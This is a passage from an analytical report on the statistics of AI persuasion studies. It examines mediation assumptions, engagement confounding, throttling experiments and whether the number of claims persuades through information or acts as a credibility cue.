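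Researchers who attribute a prompt's effect to the information it produces treat the number of claims as a *mediator*, a variable that the treatment changes and that then changes the outcome. They divide the prompt's total effect into an *indirect effect*, which runs through the number of claims, and a *direct effect*, which covers everything else the prompt does. Randomly assigning prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the total effect, but not of the direct and indirect effects separately.

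### What a mediation estimate assumes

Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010), in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, define the two effects by what would happen to the same person under different circumstances. Let T be 1 for the information prompt and 0 for the basic prompt. M(1) and M(0) are the numbers of claims a person would receive under each prompt, and Y(t, m) is her final attitude under prompt t with m claims. For each person,

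indirect effect = Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0)),

direct effect = Y(1, M(t)) − Y(0, M(t)).

Suppose the resident who opposes the lower speed limit would receive 12 claims under the information prompt and 5 under the basic prompt. The indirect effect compares her attitude after an information-prompted conversation with 12 claims and her attitude after an information-prompted conversation with only 5. The second conversation never happens, because under that prompt she would receive 12. Researchers therefore have to infer her attitude from other people's, and to do so they need an assumption called *sequential ignorability*. It has two parts:

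{Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T, given X,

Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t), given T = t and X.

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and X is everything the researchers measured about the person before treatment. The first part means that the prompt is as good as random, which random assignment guarantees. The second part means that the number of claims is also as good as random among people with the same prompt and the same X. Every number of claims must also be possible under both prompts.

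Imai and colleagues call the assumption untestable, so a larger experiment of the same kind would not settle whether it holds. Researchers also can't make the assumption hold by adjusting for how many questions the resident asked the chatbot, because the prompt may have influenced her questions and X may include only what came before the prompt.

### Why conversations break the assumption

People partly determine how many claims they receive. A resident who is curious about the speed limit asks about buses, costs and accidents, and each answer adds claims, while a resident who types "ok" receives fewer. If curious people are also more open to changing their minds, conversations with many claims will show more attitude change even if the claims have no effect.

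In the invented example below, half the people under each prompt are engaged and half are reserved. Each claim adds 0.1 pp, being engaged adds 3.2 pp, and the information prompt's tone adds 1.6 pp. Everyone also moves 3.8 pp for other reasons.

| Prompt | Person | Claims | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Reserved | 2 | 4 pp |
| Basic | Engaged | 10 | 8 pp |
| Information | Reserved | 6 | 6 pp |
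| Information | Engaged | 14 | 10 pp |

The information prompt raises the effect by 2 pp for both kinds of people. It adds 4 claims, so the true indirect effect is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 pp, one fifth of the total.

A researcher who can't tell who is engaged compares people under the same prompt. Those who saw 8 more claims moved 4 pp further, which suggests 0.5 pp per claim. Multiplying by the 4 extra claims gives an indirect effect of 2 pp, so information appears to account for the whole effect when it accounts for only a fifth of it.

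The error can also make claims look less persuasive than they are. A sceptic may keep demanding evidence and receive many claims without changing their mind, while someone who is convinced early may leave after two turns. A mediation estimate therefore isn't automatically an upper limit on the effect of claims.

This problem affects one of the more striking results in the study of expert persuaders. In the study's first experiment, the AI was 4.6 to 8.2 pp more persuasive than the different groups of humans. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the logarithm of the number of claims in each conversation, humans were 0.9 pp less persuasive than the AI (interval from 3.0 pp less to 1.1 pp more). When they also included the length-limited AI, humans were 1.4 pp more persuasive (0.1 pp less to 3.0 pp more).

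The researchers cautiously conclude that the number of claims may account for much of the AI's advantage. But if more engaged people prompted more claims and were also easier to persuade, adjusting for the number of claims removed too much of the gap. The statistical model allows for lasting differences between participants, many of whom had several conversations. This should reduce the problem but can't eliminate it.

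### What averaging by prompt assumes instead

The British estimate of 0.30 pp per claim avoids the engagement problem because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to prompts and compared the average for each group. Each group had about the same mix of engaged and reserved people.

This method relies on a different assumption, called an *exclusion* assumption, that a prompt affects attitudes only through the number of claims. In the invented example, the averages are 6 claims and 6 pp under the basic prompt, and 10 claims and 8 pp under the information prompt. The slope is again 2 pp over 4 claims, or 0.5 pp per claim. Engagement no longer distorts the slope, but the calculation attributes to the claims the 1.6 pp that came from the prompt's tone.

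With several prompts, the assumption can be a little weaker. Prompts may affect attitudes in other ways, as long as those other effects don't rise or fall with the number of claims:

estimated slope = true slope + Cov(other effects, claims) / Var(claims).

Cov, the covariance, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together across the prompts. The information prompt is the obvious source of confounding, because it produced the most claims and also instructed the model on how to present them. At least five other features could have changed along with the number of claims.

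| Feature | How it could persuade without more information | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A long reply may look like the product of more effort | Vary the claims but fix the number of words |
| Confidence | A firm statement may suggest that the speaker knows | Present the same facts with and without "probably" |
| Specificity | "From 41 to 29" sounds better researched than "by more than a quarter" | Round the figures in one version |
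| Tone | A dry reply may seem less pushy than an emotional one | Give the same facts in two tones |
| Perceived expertise | Names of studies and experts may impress people who ignore the findings | Keep the findings but drop the names |

There is some evidence that length is not the real cause. In the study of expert persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, even though only the claim count contains counting errors. This result does not help rule out the other four features.

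The reward model offers a further check. On the open-source models, it raised the average number of claims by 1.15 and persuasion by 2.32 pp. At 0.30 pp per claim, the additional claims would account for

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 pp,

or 15 percent of the gain. For the commercial models in the third British experiment, the same calculation gives 0.32 × 0.30 ≈ 0.10 pp of a 0.80 pp gain, or 12 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues present the reward model as evidence for the role of information, since it raised both quantities where it worked best. But unless each of these claims was worth far more than 0.30 pp, most of the improvement must have come from something other than their number. The reward model may have picked more relevant facts, better reasoning or a more agreeable style.

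Their estimate that information density explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all conditions needs an even stronger assumption, because it also compares different language models. A newer model may supply more claims than an older one, but it probably also reasons and writes better.

### Words of certainty as a rival explanation

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found evidence that confidence is a mediator. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions with two answer choices each. 180 people worked alone, 354 chatted with another participant, and 354 chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a computer randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned extra money for correct answers, and human persuaders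 earned extra money when the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader had argued for.

When Claude argued for an answer, people chose it 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent when a human argued for it. Claude's advantage was 7.6 points (interval 4.7 to 10.6) overall, 3.5 points when the persuader argued for the right answer, and 10.3 points when the persuader argued for the wrong one.

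Liu and colleagues then looked for features of the text that might explain the difference. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and humans about 14. Claude also used more *maximizers* ("absolutely", "completely") than humans, but fewer *boosters* ("very", "really") and *hedges* ("maybe", "probably").

The table shows how much of Claude's advantage each feature accounted for, in points of compliance. The first column of estimates comes from separate models, and the second from a joint model that also included emotional tone.

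| Feature | Separate models (95% interval) | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 6.54 (−0.02 to 12.20) | 4.84 (−1.42 to 10.89) |
| Maximizers per 100 words | 1.53 (0.77 to 2.77) | 1.41 (0.72 to 2.69) |
| Boosters per 100 words | 0.05 (−0.77 to 0.94) | 0.30 (p = 0.48) |
| Hedges per 100 words | −0.41 (−1.19 to 0.32) | −0.18 (p = 0.68) |

In the joint model, words account for 4.84 of the 7.93 points, or 61 percent, and maximizers for 18 percent. Maximizers were the only feature with a clear indirect effect, but the estimate for words is very imprecise, so the results don't support the conclusion that certainty mattered and quantity did not.

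This is probably because Claude wrote about five times as much as the humans. Probably few humans wrote as much as Claude, so the statistical model can hardly separate the effect of writing more from the effect of the writer being Claude. This violates the requirement that each value of the mediator be possible under both treatments.

Liu and colleagues didn't count claims, so they didn't directly compare certainty with information. Certainty and information often appeared together. For a question about the painter Edvard Munch, one human persuader wrote only that he knew Munch well and that Munch had painted *The Scream*. Claude wrote that the answer was "definitely" *The Scream*, described the distorted face and the orange sky, and added that the painting had sold for about 120 million. A quiz taker persuaded by Claude could have been responding to its confidence or to the details. "Definitely"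 isn't among the eight maximizers on the researchers' list, so their measure didn't capture the certainty here. They describe the mediation results as exploratory and warn that maximizers may be a proxy for features they didn't measure.

A follow-up compared DeepSeek v3 with the human persuaders from the first experiment. In the joint model, DeepSeek's style raised compliance by 3.2 points, while unmeasured features lowered it by 4.6. Offsetting effects like these are possible, and Imai and colleagues note that a total effect near zero can hide a large indirect one. But this example is weak evidence, partly because participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments. The overall estimates also point in opposite directions, since the simple averages put DeepSeek 3.2 points ahead of the humans, while the mediation analysis starts from a total effect of −0.75 points.

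Hackenburg and colleagues tested the certainty explanation in their study of expert persuaders and found no support for it. Their AI used fewer maximizers, boosters, and hedges than the humans did, and adjusting for all three did not reduce the AI's advantage. If maximizers persuade people, the humans should have benefited from using more of them.

Both results may be right, because the tasks differ. A quiz partner either knows who painted *The Scream* or doesn't, so confidence is a reasonable clue to the answer, but it is a much poorer clue to whether Britain should adopt a policy. The second study also told its AI to argue with information, and the humans it faced included champion debaters, who were presumably confident.

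Both studies also measured confidence by counting particular words, which captures only part of it. In another conversation, Claude wrongly told a quiz taker that Darwin's ship was "actually called the HMS Endeavour", a very confident statement that contains no maximizers. The reply from Hackenburg and colleagues therefore rules out these words as the source of the AI's advantage, but not confidence in general.

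### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Researchers can't test sequential ignorability, but they can ask how badly it would have to fail to change their conclusion. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, consider the assumption too strong for many applied studies and recommend this kind of *sensitivity analysis*. They vary the assumed correlation between the unexplained variation in the mediator and the unexplained variation in the outcome, meaning the variation that the statistical model doesn't account for.

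A simpler version works for the invented example. Within each prompt,

observed slope = true slope + effect of engagement / additional claims that engaged people receive.

The observed slope is 0.5 percentage points per claim, and engaged people receive 8 more claims than reserved people. A researcher who doesn't know the effect of engagement can try several values.

| Assumed effect of engagement | Effect per claim | Indirect effect of the prompt | Share of the 2 pp total |
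|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pp | 0.50 pp | 2.0 pp | 100% |
| 1 pp | 0.375 pp | 1.5 pp | 75% |
| 2 pp | 0.25 pp | 1.0 pp | 50% |
| 3.2 pp (the true value) | 0.10 pp | 0.4 pp | 20% |
| 4 pp | 0 pp | 0 pp | 0% |

If engagement adds 4 pp, the claim count explains none of the effect. Deciding whether 4 pp is plausible takes judgement, but other measurements can help. In the conspiracy experiments, the effect was about 4 points larger among participants whose trust in AI was two points higher. An unmeasured difference with that much influence would reduce the indirect effect in this example to zero.

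Sensitivity analysis needs no new data, but it gives a range of answers, and the range can be too wide to be useful. It also covers only the causes that the researcher thought to vary. The table above, for example, does not cover errors in counting claims.

### Setting the number of claims directly

A researcher could instead randomize the number of claims, for example by having the chatbot make exactly 5 to some people and 15 to others. Curious people could no longer draw out more claims than everyone else, so engagement would not bias the comparison. Limiting the length of an AI's messages is a less precise way to do this.

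Bullock, Green and Ha argue in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) that some threats to conclusions about mediators remain even in experiments, and that psychologists have paid these threats little attention.

One difficulty is that changing the mediator usually changes something else. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human-length messages at human speed, the restriction affected information most, as the researchers expected. People's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. But their sense of being understood also fell by 6.8 points and their enjoyment by 6.4, and they rated the AI 7.5 points more human.

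Another difficulty is that people differ in how many claims the information prompt adds to their conversations and in whether claims persuade them. Suppose the prompt gives 8 additional claims to people who ask many questions and none to quiet people, but claims persuade only the quiet people.

| Person | Additional claims from the prompt | Effect of each claim | True indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
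| Asks many questions | 8 | 0 pp | 0 pp |
| Quiet | 0 | 0.6 pp | 0 pp |
| Average | 4 | 0.3 pp | 0 pp |

One experiment could correctly find that the prompt adds 4 claims on average, and another that each claim adds 0.3 percentage points on average. Multiplying the two gives 1.2 percentage points, even though nobody in the table changes her attitude because of the additional claims. This is why *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search Intervention*, by Keele, Tingley and colleagues, says that randomizing both the treatment and the intermediate variable is still not enough to identify a mechanism.

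Researchers can avoid part of the problem by asking a narrower question. The *controlled direct effect* is the effect a prompt would still have if everyone received the same number of claims:

controlled direct effect = average of Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), for a fixed m.

In the earlier example with engaged and reserved people, fixing the number of claims at 10 for everyone leaves 1.6 points of the information prompt's 2 percentage point effect. An experiment that randomizes both the prompt and the number of claims can estimate that remaining effect directly, if the chatbot follows its instructions.

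The political scientists Acharya, Blackwell and Sen have promoted a method for experiments that randomize only the prompt. The researcher first estimates each claim's effect on attitudes, adjusting for shared causes of claims and attitudes. The researcher then subtracts the claims' contribution from each person's attitude and compares the prompts again. Unlike an ordinary mediation analysis, this method can adjust for things the prompt changed, such as how many questions people asked. But the researcher must still measure every important shared cause of claims and attitudes. In a conversation, questions lead to claims and claims lead to more questions, so it is hard to tell which came first.

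The controlled direct effect also doesn't measure how much of the effect came from the number of claims. The 0.4 pp that disappears in the example equals the indirect effect only because each claim is equally persuasive under both prompts. If a friendlier prompt also made each claim more convincing, the part that disappears would combine the effect of making more claims with the effect of making each one more convincing.

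Even a perfect experiment on the number of claims wouldn't explain why more claims persuade more. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations that their data can't distinguish. Each claim may add a little persuasion, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The last is what Petty and Cacioppo call a peripheral cue, and supplying unrelated facts would be one way to test it.

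### Treating features of a text as separate treatments

A different approach, from the political scientists Fong and Grimmer, treats the many features of every message as hidden treatments. Researchers randomly assign each person to read one of many texts. They label the texts for features such as the number of claims or the degree of certainty, and estimate the effect of each feature across the texts.

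This removes the influence of engaged readers, because nobody chooses what to read, but unlabelled features can still bias the estimate. If texts with more claims also sound more confident and nobody labels confidence, the estimated effect of the claims will include the effect of confidence. The method also needs many different texts. With only one fact-heavy message and one story, a researcher can't tell which of the many differences between them mattered.

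Imai and Nakamura extended this approach to texts written by language models. A model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, and researchers with access to those numbers can use them to adjust for features they never thought to label. This requires an open model, since companies such as OpenAI don't release the internal representations of their best systems. The feature of interest also has to vary separately from the rest of the text. If every message with many claims is also long, specific and confident, no adjustment can separate the effects of these four features.

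Both methods fit single messages better than conversations. In a conversation, the chatbot's second message already depends on the person's first reply, which brings the engagement problem back. Single messages are still worth studying, because in the British experiments they had about two thirds of the effect of conversations.

### Measuring belief after every message

Most experiments measure attitudes only before and after the conversation, so they can't show which part of it changed the person's mind. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) also asked people to rate their belief after every chatbot message. They analysed 255 completed conversations, most of them with GPT-5 arguing against the person's view. In 106 of these, people discussed a decision from their own lives, such as whether to leave a job.

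People's beliefs followed two broad patterns. In one group of 44 people, beliefs hardly moved. In another group of 40, beliefs moved a long way early on, drifted partly back and then settled. The average final change in the second group was about eleven times as large as in the first. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping depends largely on how much people's beliefs moved, so it may not reflect two kinds of people.

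When someone changes her mind early in a conversation, the total claim count includes claims made after the change. Suppose the chatbot makes 5 claims in each of three messages, and the resident's support for the lower speed limit goes from 30 to 36, then to 37, and back to 36. Over the whole conversation, her support rises 6 points for 15 claims, or 0.4 points per claim. But the first 5 claims produced all of that rise, at 1.2 points each, and the other 10 produced no net change. Early change like this could be one reason why the Concise debunking conversations worked at least as well with fewer claims.

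The results on strategies are much less informative. GPT-5.1 rated each message from 0 to 2 on its use of logic, emotion and authority. In 32 conversations, heavier use of authority was associated with less persuasion (p = 0.048), while logic and emotion had no clear association with it. Moore and colleagues found the same pattern in the 750 debates they used from Salvi and colleagues' experiment (p = 0.031 for authority). But in a separate analysis, people whose beliefs changed a lot had received more emotional messages.

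The result for authority is slight evidence that perceived expertise isn't the hidden cause of the information prompt's success. But invoking a doctor's opinion isn't the same as sounding like an expert. The rating for logic also isn't a count of claims, so its weak association with persuasion is little evidence about the effect of information. The analysis related each conversation's average ratings to its overall change in belief. It didn't use the belief ratings between messages, and the engagement problem remains.

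It would be better to use these ratings to compare messages within the same conversation. If the resident's opinion shifts more after messages with many claims than after messages with few, her general openness can't explain the difference, because it is the same throughout. Her questions still influence the next message, so the researcher should also randomize the number of claims at each turn.

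People who are asked for their belief after every message may repeat their last answer to seem consistent, or pay more attention to their opinion than they normally would. The researcher could measure this by asking half the participants only at the beginning and the end.

### A checklist for claims about mediation

A reader can use the following checks when a study concludes that information explains an AI's persuasive effect.

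- Find out what the researchers randomized. If they randomized only the prompt or the persuader, the role of information rests on further assumptions.
- See whether they compared individual conversations or averages for each condition. Engagement can distort the first comparison, and other effects of the prompt can distort both.
- List what else changes with the number of claims, starting with length, confidence, specificity, tone and perceived expertise.
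- Check that an ordinary mediation analysis adjusts only for things measured before the conversation.
- Compare the sizes of the estimates and their intervals. A mediator that "lost significance" may still have the largest estimate.
- Check whether the groups overlap. If one persuader always writes far more than the other, adjusting for length is mostly guesswork.
- Ask how accurately the researchers measured each mediator, since a badly measured one will look weak.
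- Look for a sensitivity analysis, and compare the hidden cause it would take with a known one, such as trust in AI.
- Multiply the estimated effect per claim by the change in claims in another experiment. If the result is far from the actual change in persuasion, as with the reward model, the count is missing something.
- Look for an experiment that changed the number of claims directly, and check what else it changed.

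## Limiting how much the AI can say

Part of the study of expert persuaders comes closest to an experiment that directly changes the number of claims. After AI had been more persuasive than both ordinary people and elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues forced it to write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters, and its lead disappeared. They conclude that AI wins by supplying more information. That may be right, but the limit changed other things too, and the study's results also fit an explanation in which claims matter much less.

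### AI against expert humans

The study ran from October 2025 to May 2026. Three of its four experiments measured attitudes, and the other measured donations. In the attitude experiments, participants talked by text about one of ten British policies, for a median of six turns and 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI.

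The human persuaders came from four backgrounds:

- 132 ordinary people
- 87 ordinary people who had come through a four-round persuasion tournament
- 56 elite debaters with world championship experience, who chose their issues, researched them in advance and held about five practice conversations each
- 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, who received the issues a week ahead

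The best persuaders could win bonuses of £1,000. The persuaders competed against six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all given the information prompt from the earlier British experiments.

The AI's effect was about 13.9 percentage points compared with the control group. This was 6.0 points larger than the debaters' effect, 5.9 points larger than the canvassers' (interval 4.3 to 7.5) and as much as 8.2 points larger than ordinary people's. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans.

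Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately, because a few individuals could be much more persuasive than the average. Their method pulls extreme estimates towards the group average, since someone with only a few conversations can seem unusually persuasive by luck. The most persuasive individual, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 pp, which was 4 pp below the AI's.

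The human persuaders also reported that, in 71 percent of their conversations, they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. That fits the earlier finding that such techniques add little, but the comparison isn't randomized because the persuaders chose their own approach.

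### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The second experiment therefore added a throttled AI, with limits on the length and speed of its replies.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day according to how much it had written so far:

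target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p).

E is the desired average length (51 words), M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the data already collected. If a model has averaged 59 words by the halfway point, its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 59) / 0.5 = 43 words. This controls the average length but not the length of each message. The throttled AI averaged 55 words.

The same experiment included a coaching tool to help the human debaters improve. It let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have written at key moments.

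| | Words per reply | Delay | Turns | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 6.5 | About 37 | |
| Throttled AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 6.4 | About 12 | −4.2 pp |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.7 | About 4.6 | −4.1 pp |

Limiting how much the AI could say reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points (interval 2.8 to 5.5). The limited AI and the coached debaters differed by 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

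In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) points out that the tie required both coaching the debaters and limiting how much the AI could say. The limit contributed more than the coaching, though. Coaching raised the debaters' effect by only 1.0 pp (−0.5 to 2.5), so the limited AI would probably have come close to tying with uncoached debaters too. The AI's lead over the debaters shrank by more than that, from 6.0 to 4.1 pp, but the two leads come from separate experiments.

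Throttling the AI's output also left most of its effect intact. If the unrestricted AI had an effect of about 14 percentage points, the throttled version had an effect of about 10 points, or 70 percent as much, while making a third as many claims and using less than a fifth as many words.

### The case for claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI became less persuasive because it made fewer claims. Limiting how much it could say lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each, nearly twice as much as it lowered their enjoyment or their sense of being understood. The number of claims also accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of persuaders, and adjusting for it removed most of the gap between AI and humans.

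The R² of 0.89 is less decisive than it looks. It also holds among the humans alone, but that analysis has only four groups, and with four points an R² at least that high arises by chance about 6 percent of the time. The groups also differ in skill and preparation. Debaters make more claims than ordinary people, but they are presumably also better at choosing a claim and answering an objection.

The ratings are also imperfect evidence, because people who are less convinced tend to rate the arguments as weaker. Their uneven drop is still informative, because if throttling had only made the AI unpleasant to talk to, enjoyment should have fallen most.

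### What else the limit changed

Throttling changed at least three things besides the number of claims.

The most obvious confound is waiting. With a delay of 92 seconds for each of about 6.4 replies, people spent roughly ten minutes of the conversation waiting. They stayed for as many turns as the others, but they may have checked their phones or forgotten the previous point.

Length matters separately from the number of claims because a short reply has little room for explanation. Suppose the chatbot tells the resident who opposes the lower speed limit that injuries in the next town fell from 41 a year to 29. A 294-word reply can also explain why slower cars injure fewer people, why the bypass doesn't account for the fall, and how the figure relates to her commute, while a 55-word reply has room for only the figure and perhaps a question. Some of the explanation lost in the shorter reply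 is information that isn't reflected in a count of claims.

The throttled AI also seemed more human. The unrestricted AI produced 294 words in under a second, faster than anyone can type, so it was fairly obvious that it was an AI. This probably didn't matter much, because the earlier experiments with labels found little difference in persuasiveness between AI and human sources. If seeming human helps at all, it offset some of the persuasiveness lost to throttling.

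The throttled AI may not have used its 55 words well. It still had the information prompt, which is designed for an AI with room to present evidence, and a different prompt might have suited short messages better. The experiment shows how a fact-heavy strategy performs with most of its space removed, which isn't necessarily the best an AI can do in messages of human length.

Testing three more versions of the AI would separate most of these explanations. One would write 294 words but wait 92 seconds, which would measure the effect of the delay. Another would write 55 words immediately. The most useful would write 294 words immediately but make only 12 claims per conversation, using the remaining words to explain them. If this version did as badly as the throttled AI, the loss of claims would explain the drop. The number of claims would hardly matter if it did as well as the unrestricted AI.

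### Diminishing returns

The earlier British experiments associated each additional claim with 0.30 pp more persuasion. Throttling removed about 25 claims, so at that rate it should have reduced the effect by

25 × 0.30 = 7.5 pp.

The actual loss was 4.2 pp, and 7.5 is well outside its interval. Each of the 25 claims was therefore worth at most about 0.17 pp on average, since some of the loss may have come from waiting or shorter explanations. (This calculation and the others below are not in the paper.)

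The obvious explanation is diminishing returns. The British conversations averaged 5.6 claims, and a sixth claim may well persuade more than a thirty-sixth. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that this may be because models eventually run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker or less accurate material. Readers may also eventually stop absorbing even good claims.

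A logarithmic curve is a simple way to describe diminishing returns:

effect = a + b × ln(number of claims).

Each doubling of the claims then adds the same amount, so going from 5 to 10 is worth as much as going from 20 to 40. If throttling worked only by removing claims,

b = 4.2 / ln(37/12) ≈ 3.7 pp,

and each doubling adds 3.7 × ln(2), or about 2.6 pp. Any two points fit such a curve exactly, so the throttling result can't show that the curve is right. It needs testing on other comparisons.

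Coaching increased the number of claims debaters made by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent. For that increase, the curve predicts a gain of 3.7 × ln(1.54) ≈ 1.6 pp, while a straight line at 0.30 pp per claim predicts 0.5 pp. The interval for the actual gain includes both predictions and zero, so the coaching result is compatible with claims having almost any modest effect or none.

The comparisons between AI and debaters are harder to fit.

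| Comparison | Claims | Straight line | Logarithmic curve | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI against throttled AI | 37 and 12 | 7.5 pp | 4.2 pp (by construction) | 4.2 pp |
| Debaters after and before coaching | 4.6 and 3.0 | 0.5 pp | 1.6 pp | 1.0 pp |
| Throttled AI against coached debaters | 12 and 4.6 | 2.2 pp | 3.6 pp | 0.0 pp |
| Unrestricted AI against uncoached debaters | 37 and 3.0 | 10.2 pp | 9.4 pp | 6.0 pp |

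The throttled AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Both predictions for this comparison are above 1.6 pp, the upper end of the interval. The wait for the AI's replies can't explain this, because the debaters took even longer to reply. For the unrestricted AI against uncoached debaters, both predictions are more than 1.5 times the actual lead.

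If only the number of claims mattered, the curve would have to be flat from 4.6 to 12 claims and then rise by 4 percentage points between 12 and 37, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. Something else must be involved, and there are two simple possibilities.

- **Debaters get more out of each claim.** Suppose the logarithmic curve is right, but debaters persuade about 3.5 pp better than an AI that makes the same number of claims. They may choose more relevant facts, or present them better. The AI then wins by making so many more claims that their skill can't compensate.
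- **Short, slow replies are less persuasive, whoever writes them.** Suppose they cost humans and AI the same amount, D. The AI's lead over uncoached debaters is then b × ln(37/3.0) + D = 6.0, and its lead over the throttled AI is b × ln(37/12) + D = 4.2. Solving the two equations gives b ≈ 1.3 and D ≈ 2.7. Doubling the number of claims would then add only 0.9 pp, and about two thirds of the damage from throttling would come from length and delay.

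Both explanations are compatible with all four comparisons. The lost claims can explain the whole effect of throttling if debaters persuade more with each claim, but only about a third of it if short, slow replies are less persuasive in themselves.

Other evidence favours a substantial role for claims. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did when the researchers included both. In the debunking experiment, the Concise version halved the length of the conversation with no detectable loss of persuasion, so brevity alone seems to have little effect. (The logarithmic curve predicts a loss of about 1.5 points from having fewer claims, which is at the edge of that experiment's interval.) But the Concise version didn't impose the 92-second delay, so waiting could still account for much of the persuasion lost where the delay was imposed.

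The claim extractor may also explain part of the mismatch, if it splits an AI's tidy sentences into more claims than a debater's hurried ones. The real difference would then be smaller than the measured 12 versus 4.6.

Including the throttled AI shifted the comparison between AI and humans, after adjustment for the number of claims, in the humans' favour. This points to the same problem, since we would expect such a shift if the throttled AI were less persuasive than its number of claims predicts.

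### Three reasons why quantity might persuade

Even if making fewer claims caused the whole loss, it would still be unclear why more claims persuade more. The researchers offer three explanations. In the speed limit example, suppose the chatbot gives the resident 37 facts in favour of the plan.

*Accumulation* means that each fact adds a little to the persuasive effect. Fewer injuries, less noise and cheaper road repairs each shift her view slightly, so a longer list shifts it more.

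*Matching* means that a longer list is more likely to include the fact that matters to her. She doesn't care about noise or repairs, but she changes her mind when she learns that the average trip takes only 50 seconds longer. The other 36 facts did nothing. If each claim has an independent chance p of being the right one, the chance of reaching her with n claims is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If each claim independently has a 10 percent chance of matching, the chance that at least one matches is 72 percent for 12 claims and 98 percent for 37. Roughly tripling the number of claims raises that chance by only about a third, so matching alone produces diminishing returns.

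When the length of a list of facts acts as a *cue of strength*, a reader concludes, without weighing the facts, that a plan with so much evidence behind it is probably a good one.

Diminishing returns don't show which explanation is right, because both can produce them. If persuasion accumulates fact by fact, later facts add less when the best ones come first. If people instead treat the number of facts as a cue, returns can still diminish, since 37 facts may not look much more impressive than 25.

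If a large number of facts persuades people who don't evaluate them, then quantity is a persuasive technique, a way of presenting a case like praise or a celebrity endorsement. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) includes it in a list of psychological strategies for language models, where it contrasts the quantity of arguments with their quality. The paper describes using many arguments, even superficial ones, as a way to create an illusion of credibility among distracted audiences.

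The finding that information persuades better than technique would then depend partly on how the two are labeled. The number of claims would still predict attitude change, but the chatbot could replace its facts about injuries with 37 others and be just as persuasive. The ethical assessment would change too, because exploiting a mental shortcut is closer to manipulation than to rational persuasion.

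Matching has the least worrying implications. The resident changes her mind because she learns a fact relevant to her own objection, which is how people hope an argument will work. Matching would also mean that the AI's making many claims is an inefficient substitute for knowing what she cares about.

### Evidence on quantity as a cue

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) varied the length of a message separately from its content in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*. They asked 120 psychology students to list what they knew about preserving the environment and what they had done about it. One or two weeks later, the students read an interview with someone who argued against preservation. The interview contained three arguments, either strong or weak, in a long or a short version. The long versions were about twice as long as the short ones and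 somewhat more detailed, but presented essentially the same information.

Among students who had listed little, the long interviews shifted opinions about 1.5 points further than the short ones on a 15-point scale. Among those who had listed a lot, the difference was only 0.1 points, but strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones. All the students also rated the speaker as slightly more expert when his interview was long. Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn a rule that longer arguments tend to be stronger, and use it when they can't judge the content.

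The experiment had only 8 to 14 students in each cell, and the difference between the groups' responses to length was not significant by the usual test. It also varied the number of words per argument rather than the number of arguments. Petty and Cacioppo varied the number of arguments in a 1984 experiment and found that people who were apparently relying on such rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three.

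Participants in the AI experiments had to read and reply, so they were probably more attentive than the people these theories describe as relying on cues. But attention isn't enough if they can't evaluate what they read. Thirty-seven claims in about 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, too fast to check most of them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell what matters most. A long list may therefore be so hard to evaluate that its length becomes persuasive.

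The AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 percentage points for those near the bottom of the knowledge range and 5.4 for those near the top. Given Wood and colleagues' result, we would expect this if quantity were a cue. But people who know less also have more to learn, so we would expect the same pattern from accumulation or matching.

### What remained after several months

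How long the attitude change lasts is another clue. According to the elaboration likelihood model, attitudes people form by thinking about arguments last longer than attitudes they form from cues. If the AI's additional claims worked mainly as a cue, its advantage should fade faster than the effect of human persuaders who make fewer claims.

In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the attitude experiments rated the policies again, between 5 and 10 months after their conversations.

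| | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
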